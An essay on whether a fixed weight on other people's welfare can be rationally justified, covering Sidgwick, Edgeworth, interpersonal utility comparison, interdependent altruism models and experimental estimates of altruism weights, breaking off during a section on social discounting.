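# Fixed altruism coefficients: can a constant weight on other people's welfare be rationally justified?

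## The formula and the question it raises

An altruism coefficient, or altruism weight, measures how much a person values someone else's welfare relative to their own. Economists use it in models of gifts, bargains and saving for future generations, and moral philosophers use it to compare rival views of how much people owe each other. Many models hold the number fixed, largely because this keeps the mathematics simple. Whether a person could have good reason to hold it fixed, and at what size, is a separate question, disputed since the nineteenth century.

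The usual formula is:

U = u(self) + a × (sum of others' u)

Here u is a person's welfare, meaning how well their own life goes, leaving out any concern they have for others. U is their overall utility, which represents all their preferences, including concern for others. The altruism weight is a.

Suppose Ana has a free Saturday. If she rests, she gains 10 units of welfare and her two neighbours gain nothing. If she helps them move house, she gains only 2 units, but each neighbour gains 8. Resting gives her an overall utility of 10, and helping gives 2 + 16a, where a is the weight she puts on their welfare. She therefore prefers to rest if a is below 0.5 and to help if it is above. At a weight of 0.5, she requires a gain of two units for others for each unit she gives up. In general she requires 1/a units, so a person with a weight of 0.01 requires a hundred.

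With a = 0, the neighbours drop out of the sum and Ana rests. This is egoism, the view that a person has reason to pursue only their own good. With a = 1, helping has the larger total, 18 to 10. This is impartial utilitarianism, on which the best act produces the most total welfare and the agent's own welfare counts the same as anyone else's. In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) use "limited altruism" for values of a between 0 and 1, where a person gives others some weight but less than they give themselves.

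### Sidgwick's two rational ends

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick worked out the case for each end of the scale and could not choose between them. In *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907; first published 1874), he examined three ways of deciding what to do: egoism, the rules of common-sense morality, and utilitarianism. He came to think that common-sense morality, on reflection, rests on principles a utilitarian can accept, but he could not reconcile egoism with utilitarianism in the same way.

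Sidgwick starts from what an egoist has to concede before a utilitarian can argue with him. If the egoist claims that his own happiness is good absolutely, as part of the good of the universe, the utilitarian can reply that the next person's happiness is just as much a part of it. But the egoist can instead claim only that his happiness is the rational end for him, and Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of that position. Common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental", and each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction has no bearing on what a person should ultimately aim at.

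Accepting benevolence does not remove the difficulty. A person may find it self-evident that other people's happiness is as worthy an aim as their own, and still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness to anything. Sidgwick held both views, and told his critics he was no more convinced that it was reasonable to aim at general happiness than at one's own. He named this conflict the "Dualism of the Practical Reason" and traced it to the sermons of Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist. In *Sidgwick's Ethics*, Skelton defines the dualism as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality".

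A God who rewarded benevolence would remove the conflict between benevolence and self-interest, because helping others would then always benefit the helper. Sidgwick considered this solution but would not assume that such a God exists. The first edition of his book ended on the word "failure". For the second, he cut most of the last paragraph but left the conflict unresolved.

In the formula's terms, Sidgwick had two rational values of a, 0 and 1, and no principle for ranking them. Ana has a good reason to rest and a good reason to help. This does not justify an intermediate weight such as 0.5, which needs its own argument, just as a judge who finds two witnesses equally credible cannot conclude that the truth lies halfway between their stories.

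### Edgeworth's fraction

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), published seven years after Sidgwick's first edition, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed the intermediate weight. He objected that Sidgwick's division was incomplete because between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism there could be "an indefinite number of impure methods", in which the happiness of others "counts for a fraction" rather than for nothing or for one.

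Edgeworth wrote the algebra in a footnote about two people striking a bargain. One has utility P and the other has utility Π. If the first sympathises with the second, they try to maximise P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". The second likewise maximises Π + μP. With λ in place of a, P + λΠ is the modern formula for the case of one other person. Edgeworth added that as the coefficients rise, the range of bargains the two might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, conjecture that his notion of sympathy came from Adam Smith by way of Herbert Spencer. For Smith, sympathising with someone means changing places with them in imagination.

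In an appendix, Edgeworth extended the idea from two people to everyone. The agent multiplies every pleasure except their own by a fraction, "a factor doubtless diminishing with what may be called the social distance", and then adds up all the pleasures. The first version of the altruism weight was therefore a schedule of weights rather than a single number, higher for a sister than for a stranger. Edgeworth described the person who uses this schedule as an "imperfectly-evolved" mortal and expected mixed utilitarianism to turn gradually into the pure kind, with every fraction rising to one. He had already sketched that end state in a book of 1877. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, quotes the passage, which imagines a soul that feels the attraction of all other people's pleasures, "an attraction not varying with the social distance".

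Edgeworth therefore used a constant weight only as an ideal, with a value of 1. He defended the fraction only as realistic. His forecast of progress does not justify it either, because it relied on Spencer's theory that people inherit the effects of their ancestors' experience, which biologists have since abandoned. Baccini shows that the same evolutionary premises led Edgeworth to rank classes, sexes and races by their capacity for happiness, and to conclude that the higher ranks should have more resources.

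When the weights fall with social distance, some altruism can also be worse than none by the utilitarian standard, as Blackorby and colleagues proved in general form. Suppose Ana gives her friends a weight of 0.5 and strangers 0.1, and must choose between two jobs. The first brings 10 units of welfare to her, none to her friends and 10 to strangers. The second brings 8 to her, 7 to her friends and none to strangers. She scores the first at 11 and the second at 11.5, so she takes the second, for a total of 15 units. A pure egoist would have taken the first, for a total of 20. This can happen only when there are three or more groups, not when the only groups are oneself and everybody else.

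Edgeworth's fraction is the one a person applies "in a calm moment", which matters for anyone who wants to estimate a. A thoroughgoing utilitarian may spend whole days on their own pleasures, since a rested and cheerful person does more good. Edgeworth did not count such days as evidence of a lower weight, so one Saturday on the sofa reveals little about Ana's a. His test was whether a person, on reflection, would deliberately give up their own greatest happiness for that of others.

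### Five ways for a weight to be constant

In the formula, one more unit of welfare for anyone else adds exactly a to overall utility, whoever receives it and however much they or others already have. This is a strong condition, and a person could accept some parts of it and reject others.

- Recipients. Ana's sister, her neighbour and a stranger abroad all get the same a. Edgeworth's schedule breaks this condition. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) depart from it in another way: they represent a person by a rule that turns the preferences of whomever they are dealing with into preferences of their own, so that there is no one fixed preference to begin with.
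- Stakes. If Ana will give up 8 units to bring others 16, she will give up 8,000 to bring them 16,000. Plenty of people would accept the first trade and balk at the second.
- Numbers. The thousandth person helped counts as much as the first. At a = 0.01, a gain of one unit each for 800 people balances a loss of 8 units to Ana, just as a gain of 800 units for one person does.
- Time. The weight is the same next year as today, and the same for people who live later. Economists often drop the second half of this. If each generation counts for 0.9 of the one before, the tenth generation counts for about 0.39 of the first.
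- Circumstances. The weight does not depend on whether Ana is rich or poor, whether a benefit is certain or a gamble, or whether her neighbours would do the same for her. Levy and Peart read Edgeworth's footnote as assuming that sympathy will normally be mutual. A person who withdrew their concern when others failed to return it would have a weight that varies with circumstances.

A parent might give their child a weight of 0.9 and a stranger 0.01, but apply both weights at every scale and on every date. These weights are constant in four of the five respects. "Constant weight" without qualification means constant in all five.

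The condition applies to units of welfare, not money. Edgeworth postulated that each further increase in a person's means adds less pleasure than the one before. If so, a poor donor loses more welfare by giving a hundred pounds than a rich one does. The two could have the same a and still give very different sums, and a donor could give more as they grow richer without any change in how much they care about others.

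### Three ways for a weight to be justified

Someone who defends a weight of, say, 0.3 might be defending any of three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that a person can use a fixed weight without contradicting themselves. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, noted that economists can define a person's utility as whatever their choices maximise. Any consistent chooser then counts as a maximiser, whether "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". By that standard, weights of 0, 0.3 and 1 are equally rational. Consistency does not even require the formula, since a person's choices might fit some function U that is not a weighted sum. A more ambitious argument would add conditions on how a reasonable person ranks risky prospects and show that only fixed weights satisfy them, as the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is supposed to do.

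A defender of 0.3 may instead claim that it is the correct weight, the one people ought to have, but would then need to say by what standard it is correct. Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, finds two readings of Sidgwick that differ on whether egoism and utilitarianism are judged by the same standard. On the first, they are competing theories of morality, so at most one of them can be right. On the second, which Brink thinks was Sidgwick's considered view, utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality and egoism the correct theory of individual rationality. The second reading leaves two correct weights, 1 for morality and 0 for rationality, so a person who asks which to act on faces the dualism again.

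The remaining claim is that a person is permitted to use the weight. Someone who says this can agree that Ana would do more good by helping and still hold that she does no wrong by resting. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests extra weight, is of this type. Blackorby and colleagues allow for such a permission by using two functions. One ranks outcomes by how good they are, and in their main case gives everyone a weight of 1. The other guides the agent's choices and may favour the agent. When the two rank acts differently, the better act goes beyond the call of duty. A permission of this kind normally covers a range of weights, because a person who may use 0.3 may surely also use 0.4. It is therefore hard to see how it could single out one weight or oblige anyone to keep using it.

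All three claims differ from the claim that the formula describes somebody. An observer might find that Ana helps exactly when others gain more than twice what she loses, and could then fairly report that her a is 0.5. Ana would not learn from this whether she should continue. Edgeworth was also describing people when he wrote that the man of his century was "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", and he expected their descendants to do better.

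In *Reasons for Altruism*, the philosopher David Schmidtz argues that people who already care about others therefore have grounds to act on that concern. He does not think this is enough, because it leaves open whether it was rational to care in the first place. He argues that caring about others gives a person more to live for, so even someone who considered only their own good would have reason to cultivate it. This is a decent argument for some weight above zero, at least for people with time and energy to spare, a condition Schmidtz attaches. It does not establish how large the weight should be, and it is hard to reconcile with a constant weight, since he thinks that people's concerns, including those for themselves, "wax and wane and change shape over time".

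Schmidtz also distinguishes concern for others from respect for them, which he defines as accepting limits on what one may do to people. He describes a man who would never violate anyone's rights but does not much care how their lives go. The formula represents only concern, so this man's altruism weight is close to zero, even though Ana could safely leave him the keys to her house.

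## Putting your own and other people's welfare on one scale

Ana was indifferent between resting and helping when her weight was 0.5, but that figure depends on scoring each neighbour's gain at 8 units. If an observer measures the neighbours' welfare in units a tenth as large, each gain becomes 80, and the weight that describes the same indifference falls to 0.05, since 2 + 160 × 0.05 = 10. Her exchange rate rises from 2 to 20, though she is no more selfish than before. A weight of 1 has the same problem, because if two people's units differ in size, counting every unit equally favours whoever has the smaller unit.

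Changing the unit used to measure another person's utility can also change the decision that a fixed weight leads to. In *On pure altruism*, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) give an example that works for any choice between two options, such as two holidays. A parent gains 1 unit more from the mountains than from the beach, and the child prefers the beach. On one scale the child loses half a unit by going to the mountains instead, and on another the child loses 2 units. Both scales match the child's ranking of the holidays, so the parent cannot use the child's preferences to decide between the scales. But a parent who adds the child's utility to their own will choose the mountains on the first scale and the beach on the second.

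The welfare scales need to share a unit but not a zero point. Adding 50 to a neighbour's welfare in every outcome changes none of Ana's comparisons, at least when the same people exist whatever she does.

### Choosing a unit

Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. An observer could then count the steps between one state and another and compare the counts across people. But a person who notices finer differences can gain more steps from the same meal or music, and so has a larger claim on everyone's concern, which is not obviously justified.

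Other methods build a scale from one person's trade-offs. Economists usually do this with gambles: if Ana is indifferent between a certain outcome and an even chance of a better or a worse one, they place the certain outcome halfway between the other two. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, use time instead of chance to measure pleasure. Both methods give a scale for only one person, so someone still has to match its unit to the units of other people's scales.

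One way to match the units is to score every person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of these scores. Harsanyi's theorem produces a weighted sum of people's utilities without determining the weights, and Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that further conditions leave equal ranges as the only solution. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities, by averaging their beliefs. Most of Brandl's conditions allow one person's range to have twice the weight of another's, and equal ranges follow only with anonymity, the condition that the rule treats everybody alike. Anonymity is a principle of fairness between people's preferences and gives no evidence that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. A person whose worst outcome is mild boredom gets the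 same range as a person whose worst outcome is agony. The scores also depend on which outcomes are on the list, because adding a much worse one moves the others' scores closer together.

Health economists often count healthy life-years. A year in full health scores 1 for anyone, and a year with an illness scores less. This makes Ana's health directly comparable with a stranger's, but it leaves out the rest of welfare.

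A fourth method starts from money and adjusts for income. In the simplest version, a given percentage rise in income adds the same welfare for everyone. Suppose Ana earns £50,000 and would give £500 to a man who earns £5,000, but would refuse if he received any less than she gave. Counted in pounds, her weight on his welfare is 1, so she looks completely impartial. Adjusted for income, she loses 1 per cent and he gains 10 per cent, so her weight is about 0.1. Researchers who estimate weights from how people split cash in a laboratory have to decide which figure to report. The adjustment also assumes that income affects everyone's welfare in the same way, which isn't true of someone with expensive medical needs.

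Two of the methods that do count welfare can also disagree. Suppose Ana is 40 and expects 40 more healthy years, while her neighbour Ben is 70 and expects 10. Ben stands to lose two of those years to an illness. Ana would give up one of her healthy years to prevent this, but not if Ben stood to lose any less.

- In healthy life-years, she gives up 1 unit to save 2, so a = 0.5.
- With equal ranges, let dying now score 0 and living out all the expected years score 1, with each year counting the same. Ana gives up 1/40, or 0.025. Ben keeps 2/10, or 0.2. So a = 0.125.

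Both weights describe the same choice, so two people who argue over whether Ana's weight should be 0.5 or 0.125 may agree entirely about what she should do.

The unit also affects whether a weight is constant. Suppose Ana applies 0.5 per healthy year to everybody. On the equal-range scale, her weight is still 0.125 for Ben, but it is 1 for a child who has 80 years ahead, because a year is a much smaller part of the child's range than of Ben's. A defender of constant weights therefore has to defend a unit too. Choosing between these two units is a moral question, because it means deciding whether a year or a whole remaining life should count the same for everyone.

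### Whether anyone can make the comparison

Some economists doubt that any unit for comparing people's welfare could be the right one. If all of Ben's utilities are multiplied by ten, the new numbers predict the same choices, including his choices between gambles. Ben's choices therefore cannot show how large his gains are compared with Ana's. Lionel Robbins argued in 1938 that comparing different people's satisfactions requires a value judgement, which observation cannot confirm.

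One reply is that all humans belong to one species, so their utility functions should have a similar structure, which would make them comparable. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, finds this argument uncompelling as it stands because it leaves out the influence of culture. Two people may inherit much the same capacities for pleasure and pain but learn to want very different things.

A more modest reply is that rough comparisons can still be useful. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes a position between exact comparison and none. Few people deny that there is reason to prefer a gain for a starving person to a slightly larger gain in money for a millionaire, and there would be no such reason if all comparisons were meaningless. But a rough comparison supports only a rough weight. Suppose Ana knows only that moving house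 with her help is worth between 4 and 16 units to each neighbour. If she is indifferent between helping and resting, her weight on their welfare could be anything from 0.25 to 1.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, avoid much of the dispute by treating the comparison as part of one person's preferences, not as a judgement about which outcome is best for society. Ana compares her loss with Ben's gain because she has to choose, and a scientist need not be able to verify her judgement. They do require some agreement between Ana and Ben, which they call midvalue consistency. If Ben thinks a rise in his pay from £20,000 to £28,000 improves his life as much as a rise from £28,000 to £40,000, Ana must think so too. This ensures that both use the same curve for Ben's welfare, although Ana still chooses the unit.

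I think this reply is enough for someone who wants to use a weight consistently, but not for someone who says that 0.3, or 1, is the correct weight. Ana could choose her units so that almost any set of trade-offs came out as a weight of 1, and she would then meet the impartial ideal without changing how she acts. An impartialist therefore needs to say that some ways of comparing people's welfare are better than others.

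### Caring about what other people care about

The usual formula puts weight on other people's own welfare, u, which leaves out their concern for anyone else. Suppose Ben cares more about whether his daughter settles at her new school than about anything in his own life. If Ana counts only Ben's own welfare, she ignores what he most wants. Simon and colleagues therefore prefer a model in which each person values the other's overall utility. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison 2011) argues similarly that if a person is glad because someone else is happy, the source of the happiness should not matter.

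The difficulty is that Ana's overall utility then depends on Ben's, which depends on hers. Write V for an overall utility that includes other people's overall utilities, and suppose that the two give each other the same weight:

V1 = u1 + a × V2

V2 = u2 + a × V1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V1 = u1 + a × u2 + a² × V1. Collecting the V1 terms gives:

V1 = (u1 + a × u2) / (1 − a²)

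If Ana's welfare is 10, Ben's is 4 and a is 0.5, then V1 is 12/0.75 = 16 and V2 is 9/0.75 = 12. These fit both equations, since 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 and 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12.

The term for Ana must be her welfare, u1, not her overall utility. Jamison points out that if an altruist's overall utility were an average of itself and the other person's, the two utilities would have to be equal, regardless of the altruist's own welfare.

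Simon and colleagues defend their model against Bell and Keeney, who argued in 2009 that it counts the same pleasure more than once. When a couple dine together, his enjoyment adds to hers, her added enjoyment adds to his, and so on without end. Solving both equations at once resolves the endless sequence and shows that the repetition doesn't distort the couple's own decisions. Dividing everything by 1 − a² changes the size of V1 but not the order in which Ana ranks her options, so the weight she puts on Ben's welfare is still a. V1 and V2 are equal only when u1 and u2 are equal, so even devoted partners can disagree about where to eat. If Ben has a different weight, b, a comment in the online discussion *Taking into account another's preferences* shows that the divisor becomes 1 − ab and Ana's effective weight on Ben's welfare remains a.

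The double counting matters when a third person adds up the results. Suppose Ana gives Ben's welfare a weight of 0.5, Ben cares only about himself, and Carla values both of their overall utilities equally. Ana's overall utility is u(Ana) + 0.5 × u(Ben) and Ben's is u(Ben), so their sum gives Ana's welfare a weight of 1 and Ben's a weight of 1.5. Carla ends up favouring the egoist because somebody else already cares about him. In the same way, a popular person would count for more than a lonely one. Simon and colleagues solve the equations for groups of this kind too, but that does not make the weights fair. If Carla wants to count Ana and Ben equally, she has to add their welfare and leave out their concern for each other.

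### Feedback among many altruists

The same thing happens whenever more than two altruists value one another's overall utility. Suppose that n people each give every other person's overall utility a weight of a:

V1 = u1 + a × (sum of the others' V)

Let S be the sum of everybody's V, including V1. The others' V then add up to S − V1, so:

(1 + a) × V1 = u1 + a × S

Adding up the n equations of this kind gives (1 + a) × S = (sum of everybody's u) + n × a × S, and therefore:

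S = (sum of everybody's u) / (1 − a(n − 1))

Putting this back into the equation for V1 gives a weighted sum of everybody's welfare. In that sum, the weight on another person's welfare divided by the weight on one's own is:

effective weight = a / (1 − a(n − 2))

With two people, the divisor is 1 and the effective weight is a. If a = 0.1, the effective weight is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, with six people and 0.5 with ten. With eleven, a(n − 1) equals 1 and the equations have no solution unless everyone's welfare adds up to zero.

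The formula makes sense only if the feedback dies away. If everyone's overall utility rises by one unit, each person's overall utility rises by another a(n − 1) units at the next step, then by [a(n − 1)]² units, and so on. These additions shrink only if a(n − 1) is below 1.

When the weights exceed that limit, solving the equations can give a perverse answer. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2020) discusses an example from the economist David Pearce in which two people each put a weight of 2 on the other's overall utility. In the only solution, both become worse off whenever either gains something they enjoy. Pearce traced the feedback step by step to show why no real process would lead there. If the first person's utility falls by 1, the second's falls by 2, which lowers the first's by a further 4, and the losses keep growing. In Jamison's version, each person starts with a welfare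 of 1. Their happiness should rise without limit as each responds to the other's, but the equations put both at −1. He therefore defines overall utility as the level that repeated updating approaches, and excludes cases where there is no such level.

In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studied when such systems determine a unique set of preferences over who gets what. He used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, tables of coefficients whose diagonal entries outweigh the rest. With all the V terms on the left-hand side of the equations, each person's row has a 1 for their own V and −a for each of the n − 1 others. In the simplest version of the condition, the diagonal dominates when 1 exceeds a(n − 1), which is the limit above.

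Bergstrom extended the theory to infinitely many people to cover an endless line of parents and children. Suppose each generation gives its own welfare a weight of 1 and its children's overall utility a weight of 0.9. The children do the same, so the first generation gives its grandchildren's welfare a weight of 0.81 and its great-grandchildren's about 0.73. Ray and Vohra note that macroeconomists commonly interpret their models this way. The weights on later generations decline even though every parent has the same concern for their own children and nobody decided that people born later should matter less.

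This causes trouble for anyone who wants a constant weight on overall utility. If everyone had a weight of 0.01, the system would break down at 101 people. At 100 people the effective weight would be 0.5, although each person would call their concern for any other person slight. The effective weight also depends on how altruistic the others are. A person with a = 0.1 has an effective weight of 0.1 if the five others in her group are egoists, and 0.167 if they are like her. The feedback can never produce the impartial ideal, an effective weight of 1. The effective weight approaches 1 as a(n − 1) does, but the system has no solution when a(n − 1) = 1.

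Simon and colleagues prevent the breakdown by making each person's weights add up to 1. If Ana gives 0.8 to her own welfare, she has 0.2 left to divide among everybody else's overall utility. Feedback then always dies away, but each new person reduces the share of the rest, so the weight is no longer constant. The convention also brings back the problem of units. Suppose there are only Ana and Ben, and each gives 0.8 to their own welfare. Ana's effective weight on Ben's welfare is then 0.2. If Ben becomes more altruistic and gives his own welfare only 0.5, Ana's effective weight on it falls to 0.125. Her attitude to him has not changed, but a unit of his overall utility now contains less of his own welfare.

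A person who puts a constant weight on others' welfare avoids these problems, because the sum does not feed back into itself. But if Ana does this, she gives no weight to Ben's hopes for his daughter beyond their effect on how his own life goes, although she can give the daughter's welfare its own weight.

### Ranking altruists without a unit

Dziewulski and Woźny try to avoid the problem of units. In their model, where a parent's preferences respond to a child's, one parent is more altruistic than another if the child likes the first parent's choices at least as well as the second's, whatever the child's preferences and whatever the options. This definition uses only rankings, so multiplying the child's utilities by ten doesn't change which parent is more altruistic. If two parents have the same tastes but put weights of 0.3 and 0.6 on the child's utility, the new scale turns those weights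 into 0.03 and 0.06, and the second parent is still the more altruistic.

Dziewulski and Woźny define an altruist, as opposed to a more altruistic person, in terms of the parent's core preferences, which the parent follows whenever the child is indifferent. An altruist is more altruistic than someone who has the same core preferences and ignores the child. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that this definition is equivalent to a Pareto condition, which requires the parent to follow the core preferences and the child's whenever the two agree. Even a parent who ignores the child altogether meets this condition, just as a = 0 satisfies the corresponding condition in the formula.

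The approach also shows why the size of a gift is a poor measure of altruism. Suppose a large gift of money makes the recipient feel so guilty that they end up worse off. A spiteful giver might then give more than an indifferent one, and an observer who looked only at the sums would misread the motive. Dziewulski and Woźny think such cases are unlikely.

The ranking doesn't cover every pair of parents. Suppose two parents both ignore their children's wishes, and one always chooses a holiday by the sea while the other always chooses the mountains. A child who loves the sea prefers the first parent's choices and a child who loves the mountains prefers the second's, so neither parent is more altruistic. Two parents who respond to their children's wishes can be unranked for the same reason, if one gives way on holidays and the other on bedtimes.

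Even where the ranking is complete, it gives only an order. It can place Ana above her brother without showing whether she requires two units or twenty for someone else for each one she gives up. It also cannot identify the impartial parent, who gives their own welfare and the child's the same weight. That parent falls somewhere between one who ignores the child and the most altruistic parent, who adopts the child's preferences and gives their own no say, but finding the point of equal weight requires comparing the size of the parent's and child's gains. The framework also covers only one chooser and one person affected, with influence running one way, so it does not address feedback or a choice between helping one person and helping several.

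## Measuring the weight that people's choices reveal

To put a number on people's altruism, rather than only rank them by it, economists offer them trades at a stated price of giving. This price is the amount a person loses for each pound that someone else gains.

Suppose Ana gets £20 in an experiment and a stranger with a similar income gets nothing. She agrees to give up £3 for him to get £10. If a is the weight she puts on his pounds relative to her own, then 10a is more than 3, so a is above 0.3. She then refuses to give up £4 for him to get £10, so a is below 0.4. Her weight is therefore about 0.35. Because the sums are small and their incomes are similar, her weight on his pounds should be close to her weight on his welfare.

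Two answers are enough to estimate a constant weight but not to check that it is constant. If the weight is constant, Ana will give up £30 to bring the stranger £100 but refuse to give up £40. If she has a pot of money to divide and each pound she passes becomes £4 for him, she will pass it all, because 4a is more than 1. If each pound becomes only £2, she will keep it all. With a constant weight on money, she will split the pot only if the amount she gives up for each pound he receives equals the weight.

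People often do split, as Zoë does in a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Social preferences*. She wins £200, keeps £140 and gives her flatmate Yvonne £60. At that split, she values another pound for Yvonne as much as another pound for herself, so her weight on Yvonne is 1. If they had £120 each, she would give up only £4 to bring Yvonne another £10, a weight of 0.4. Her weight on Yvonne therefore falls as the gap between them narrows.

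### Consistent choices at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether such choices fit any stable set of preferences. They gave 176 economics students several budgets of tokens to divide with an anonymous classmate. A token might be worth one point to the chooser and three to the classmate, or the reverse, so the price of giving a point ranged from a third of a point to three points. Each point was worth ten cents. Most students faced eight budgets, but 34 faced eleven, with prices from a quarter of a point to four points. One randomly drawn decision counted for payment.

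The test of consistency was the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the GARP of the title. If a student picks division A when she could have had B, her choice reveals that she likes A at least as much. She contradicts herself if she later picks B from a budget on which A would have left points to spare. The axiom also rules out contradictions that run through a chain of choices. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they could have come from someone maximising a single well-behaved utility function.

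Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, and only three did so by more than a small margin. By comparison, when Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78 per cent violated the axioms with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven.

Very few of these consistent students had a constant positive weight on the classmate's money:

- 40 students (23 per cent) kept everything on every budget.
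- 25 (14 per cent) always gave both people the same payoff, whatever the price.
- 11 (6 per cent) gave all the tokens to whichever person they were worth more to, as someone with a weight of 1 would.
- The other 100 fitted none of these patterns exactly.

The 11 need not all have had a weight of 1. Six of them kept everything when a token was worth the same to both people and gave everything away at a price of a half, so their choices fit any weight between 0.5 and 1. The 40 who kept everything need not have had a weight of zero either, since a student with a weight of 0.2 would also have refused to give at a price of a quarter or more.

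Andreoni and Miller divided the remaining 100 students into three groups, according to which pattern they came closest to, and fitted each group with a function that allows the weight to vary:

U = [s × own^r + (1 − s) × other^r]^(1/r)

Here "own" and "other" are the two payoffs, s is the share of concern that goes to oneself, and r determines how much the gap between the payoffs matters. The weight that a person puts on one more point for the other person is then:

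weight = ((1 − s)/s) × (own/other)^(1 − r)

If r is 1, the last term disappears and the weight is constant. For the students closest to selfishness, s was 0.758 and r was 0.621, so their weight was about 0.32 when the payoffs were equal, 0.54 when they had four times as much as the classmate, and 0.19 when the classmate had four times as much as they did. For those closest to equal division, s was 0.654 and r was −0.35, so the weights in the same three cases were 0.53, 3.4 and 0.08.

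The function ranks divisions in the same order as own^r + ((1 − s)/s) × other^r, at least when r is positive. A defender of constant weights could therefore read it as the usual formula, with a constant weight of 0.32 for the nearly selfish group, provided that welfare rises with money as money^r does. But the money in this calculation is only what a student earned in the experiment. With r at 0.621, an extra dollar would have to add about 40 per cent less welfare to a student who had earned $8 than to one who had earned $2. I doubt that anybody's welfare works like that, since both students have similar budgets outside the experiment. It is more plausible that the students cared about the division itself.

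### Being ahead and being behind

In most experiments where people divide a fixed sum, a gift both helps the recipient and reduces inequality, so the results cannot separate the wish to help from the wish to be equal. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, designed games to separate these motives. Their 467 participants, in Barcelona and Berkeley, made 1,697 decisions in 29 games, most of them with two players.

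In two of the games, the chooser could give up 100 units of money to bring the other player 400, but the starting points differed. In Barcelona, accepting would take the chooser from 600 to 500 and the other player from 300 to 700, and 33 per cent of 36 people accepted. In Berkeley, accepting would leave both players with 600, and 73 per cent of 22 people accepted. A person with a constant weight would accept both trades if the weight was above 0.25 and refuse both if it was below. However, the two games were played by different students in different cities, so something other than who ended up ahead may explain some of the gap.

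Charness and Rabin also estimated the weights from 903 choices in the two-player games together, assuming that everyone shared the same preferences and sometimes made mistakes. They left out the choices of first movers, whose payoffs could depend on what the other player did next. Their weights on the two players add up to 1, so the altruism weight is the weight on the other player divided by the weight on oneself. When they used a single weight on the other player for every situation, they got 0.212, so a = 0.212/0.788, or about 0.27. When they let that weight depend on who was ahead, they got 0.423 for a chooser who was ahead, so a = 0.73, and almost zero for one who was behind. The second version fitted the choices far better. The 0.27 is therefore an average of two quite different weights, and would predict badly in either position.

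The weight of zero is an average over people whose weights differ. About half the choosers gave up 25 units to bring the other player 350, although this left them far behind instead of equal. Their weight must have been at least 0.07. Other people had a negative weight. Andreoni and Miller let 34 of their students shrink both players' payoffs together, and eight did so at least once, mostly when the other player stood to get much more.

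Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had university students in Zurich make 117 choices between two divisions of money. Each student was ahead of the other person in some choices and behind in others, whichever division they chose. The price of changing the other person's payoff varied step by step, as in Ana's two choices. Two hundred students took part in February 2010, and 174 returned in May to make the same choices. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 who had switched back and forth as the price rose, and report that including them made little difference to the main findings.

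They used a statistical model that groups people by their choices and estimates each group's weights at the same time, without deciding in advance what kinds of people to look for. Three groups gave the clearest sorting. They report each altruism weight multiplied by 100, as the number of cents a person would pay to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar.

| Choosers | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
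|---|---|---|
| Charness and Rabin: everyone | 0.73 | about 0 |
| Bruhin and colleagues: everyone | 0.33 | about 0.1 |
| Strong altruists (about 40 per cent) | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderate altruists (about 50 per cent) | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| People averse to being behind (about 10 per cent) | about 0 | −0.78 |

Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish group, and think earlier studies mistook moderate altruists for egoists. The design of Andreoni and Miller's experiment supports this. Participants had to give up at least a quarter of a point for each point they gave someone else, so a person who put a weight of 0.15 on the other's welfare would have kept every token and looked selfish.

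The groups were fairly stable. Of the 160 students, 121 fell into the same group in February and in May, and the groups' weights hardly changed. But a strong altruist who gives up 86 cents when ahead and 19 when behind, in both months, has two stable weights rather than one. The small group averse to being behind was less consistent. Its estimated weights implied that its members would never repay another player's trust at a cost to themselves, but in a separate set of trust games they often did so when the cost was modest.

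Almost all these people were students, and most choices compared only two payoffs. Bruhin and colleagues cite a German survey of 3,500 people by Kerschbamer and Muller, in which about two thirds disliked inequality both when it favoured them and when it didn't. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, instead widened the range of choices by drawing every payoff at random from one to five. They compared 526 possible utility functions. In the one they selected, most people gave a stranger's payoff a positive weight but gave their own about nine times as much, which would put the weight a at roughly 0.11. That figure leaves out how much people minded the gap between the payoffs, which the function counts separately. People's response to a stranger's payoff also grew more than in proportion to its size, so a single weight estimated from small gains would understate how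 much they cared about large ones.

### Social distance

Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how much money people would forgo so that someone else could have $75, and how this amount changed with the closeness of the other person. In the usual procedure, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from the dearest at number 1 to an acquaintance at number 100, and then choose between money for themselves and money for the person at a given number.

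The amount fell along a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out:

v = V / (1 + k × N)

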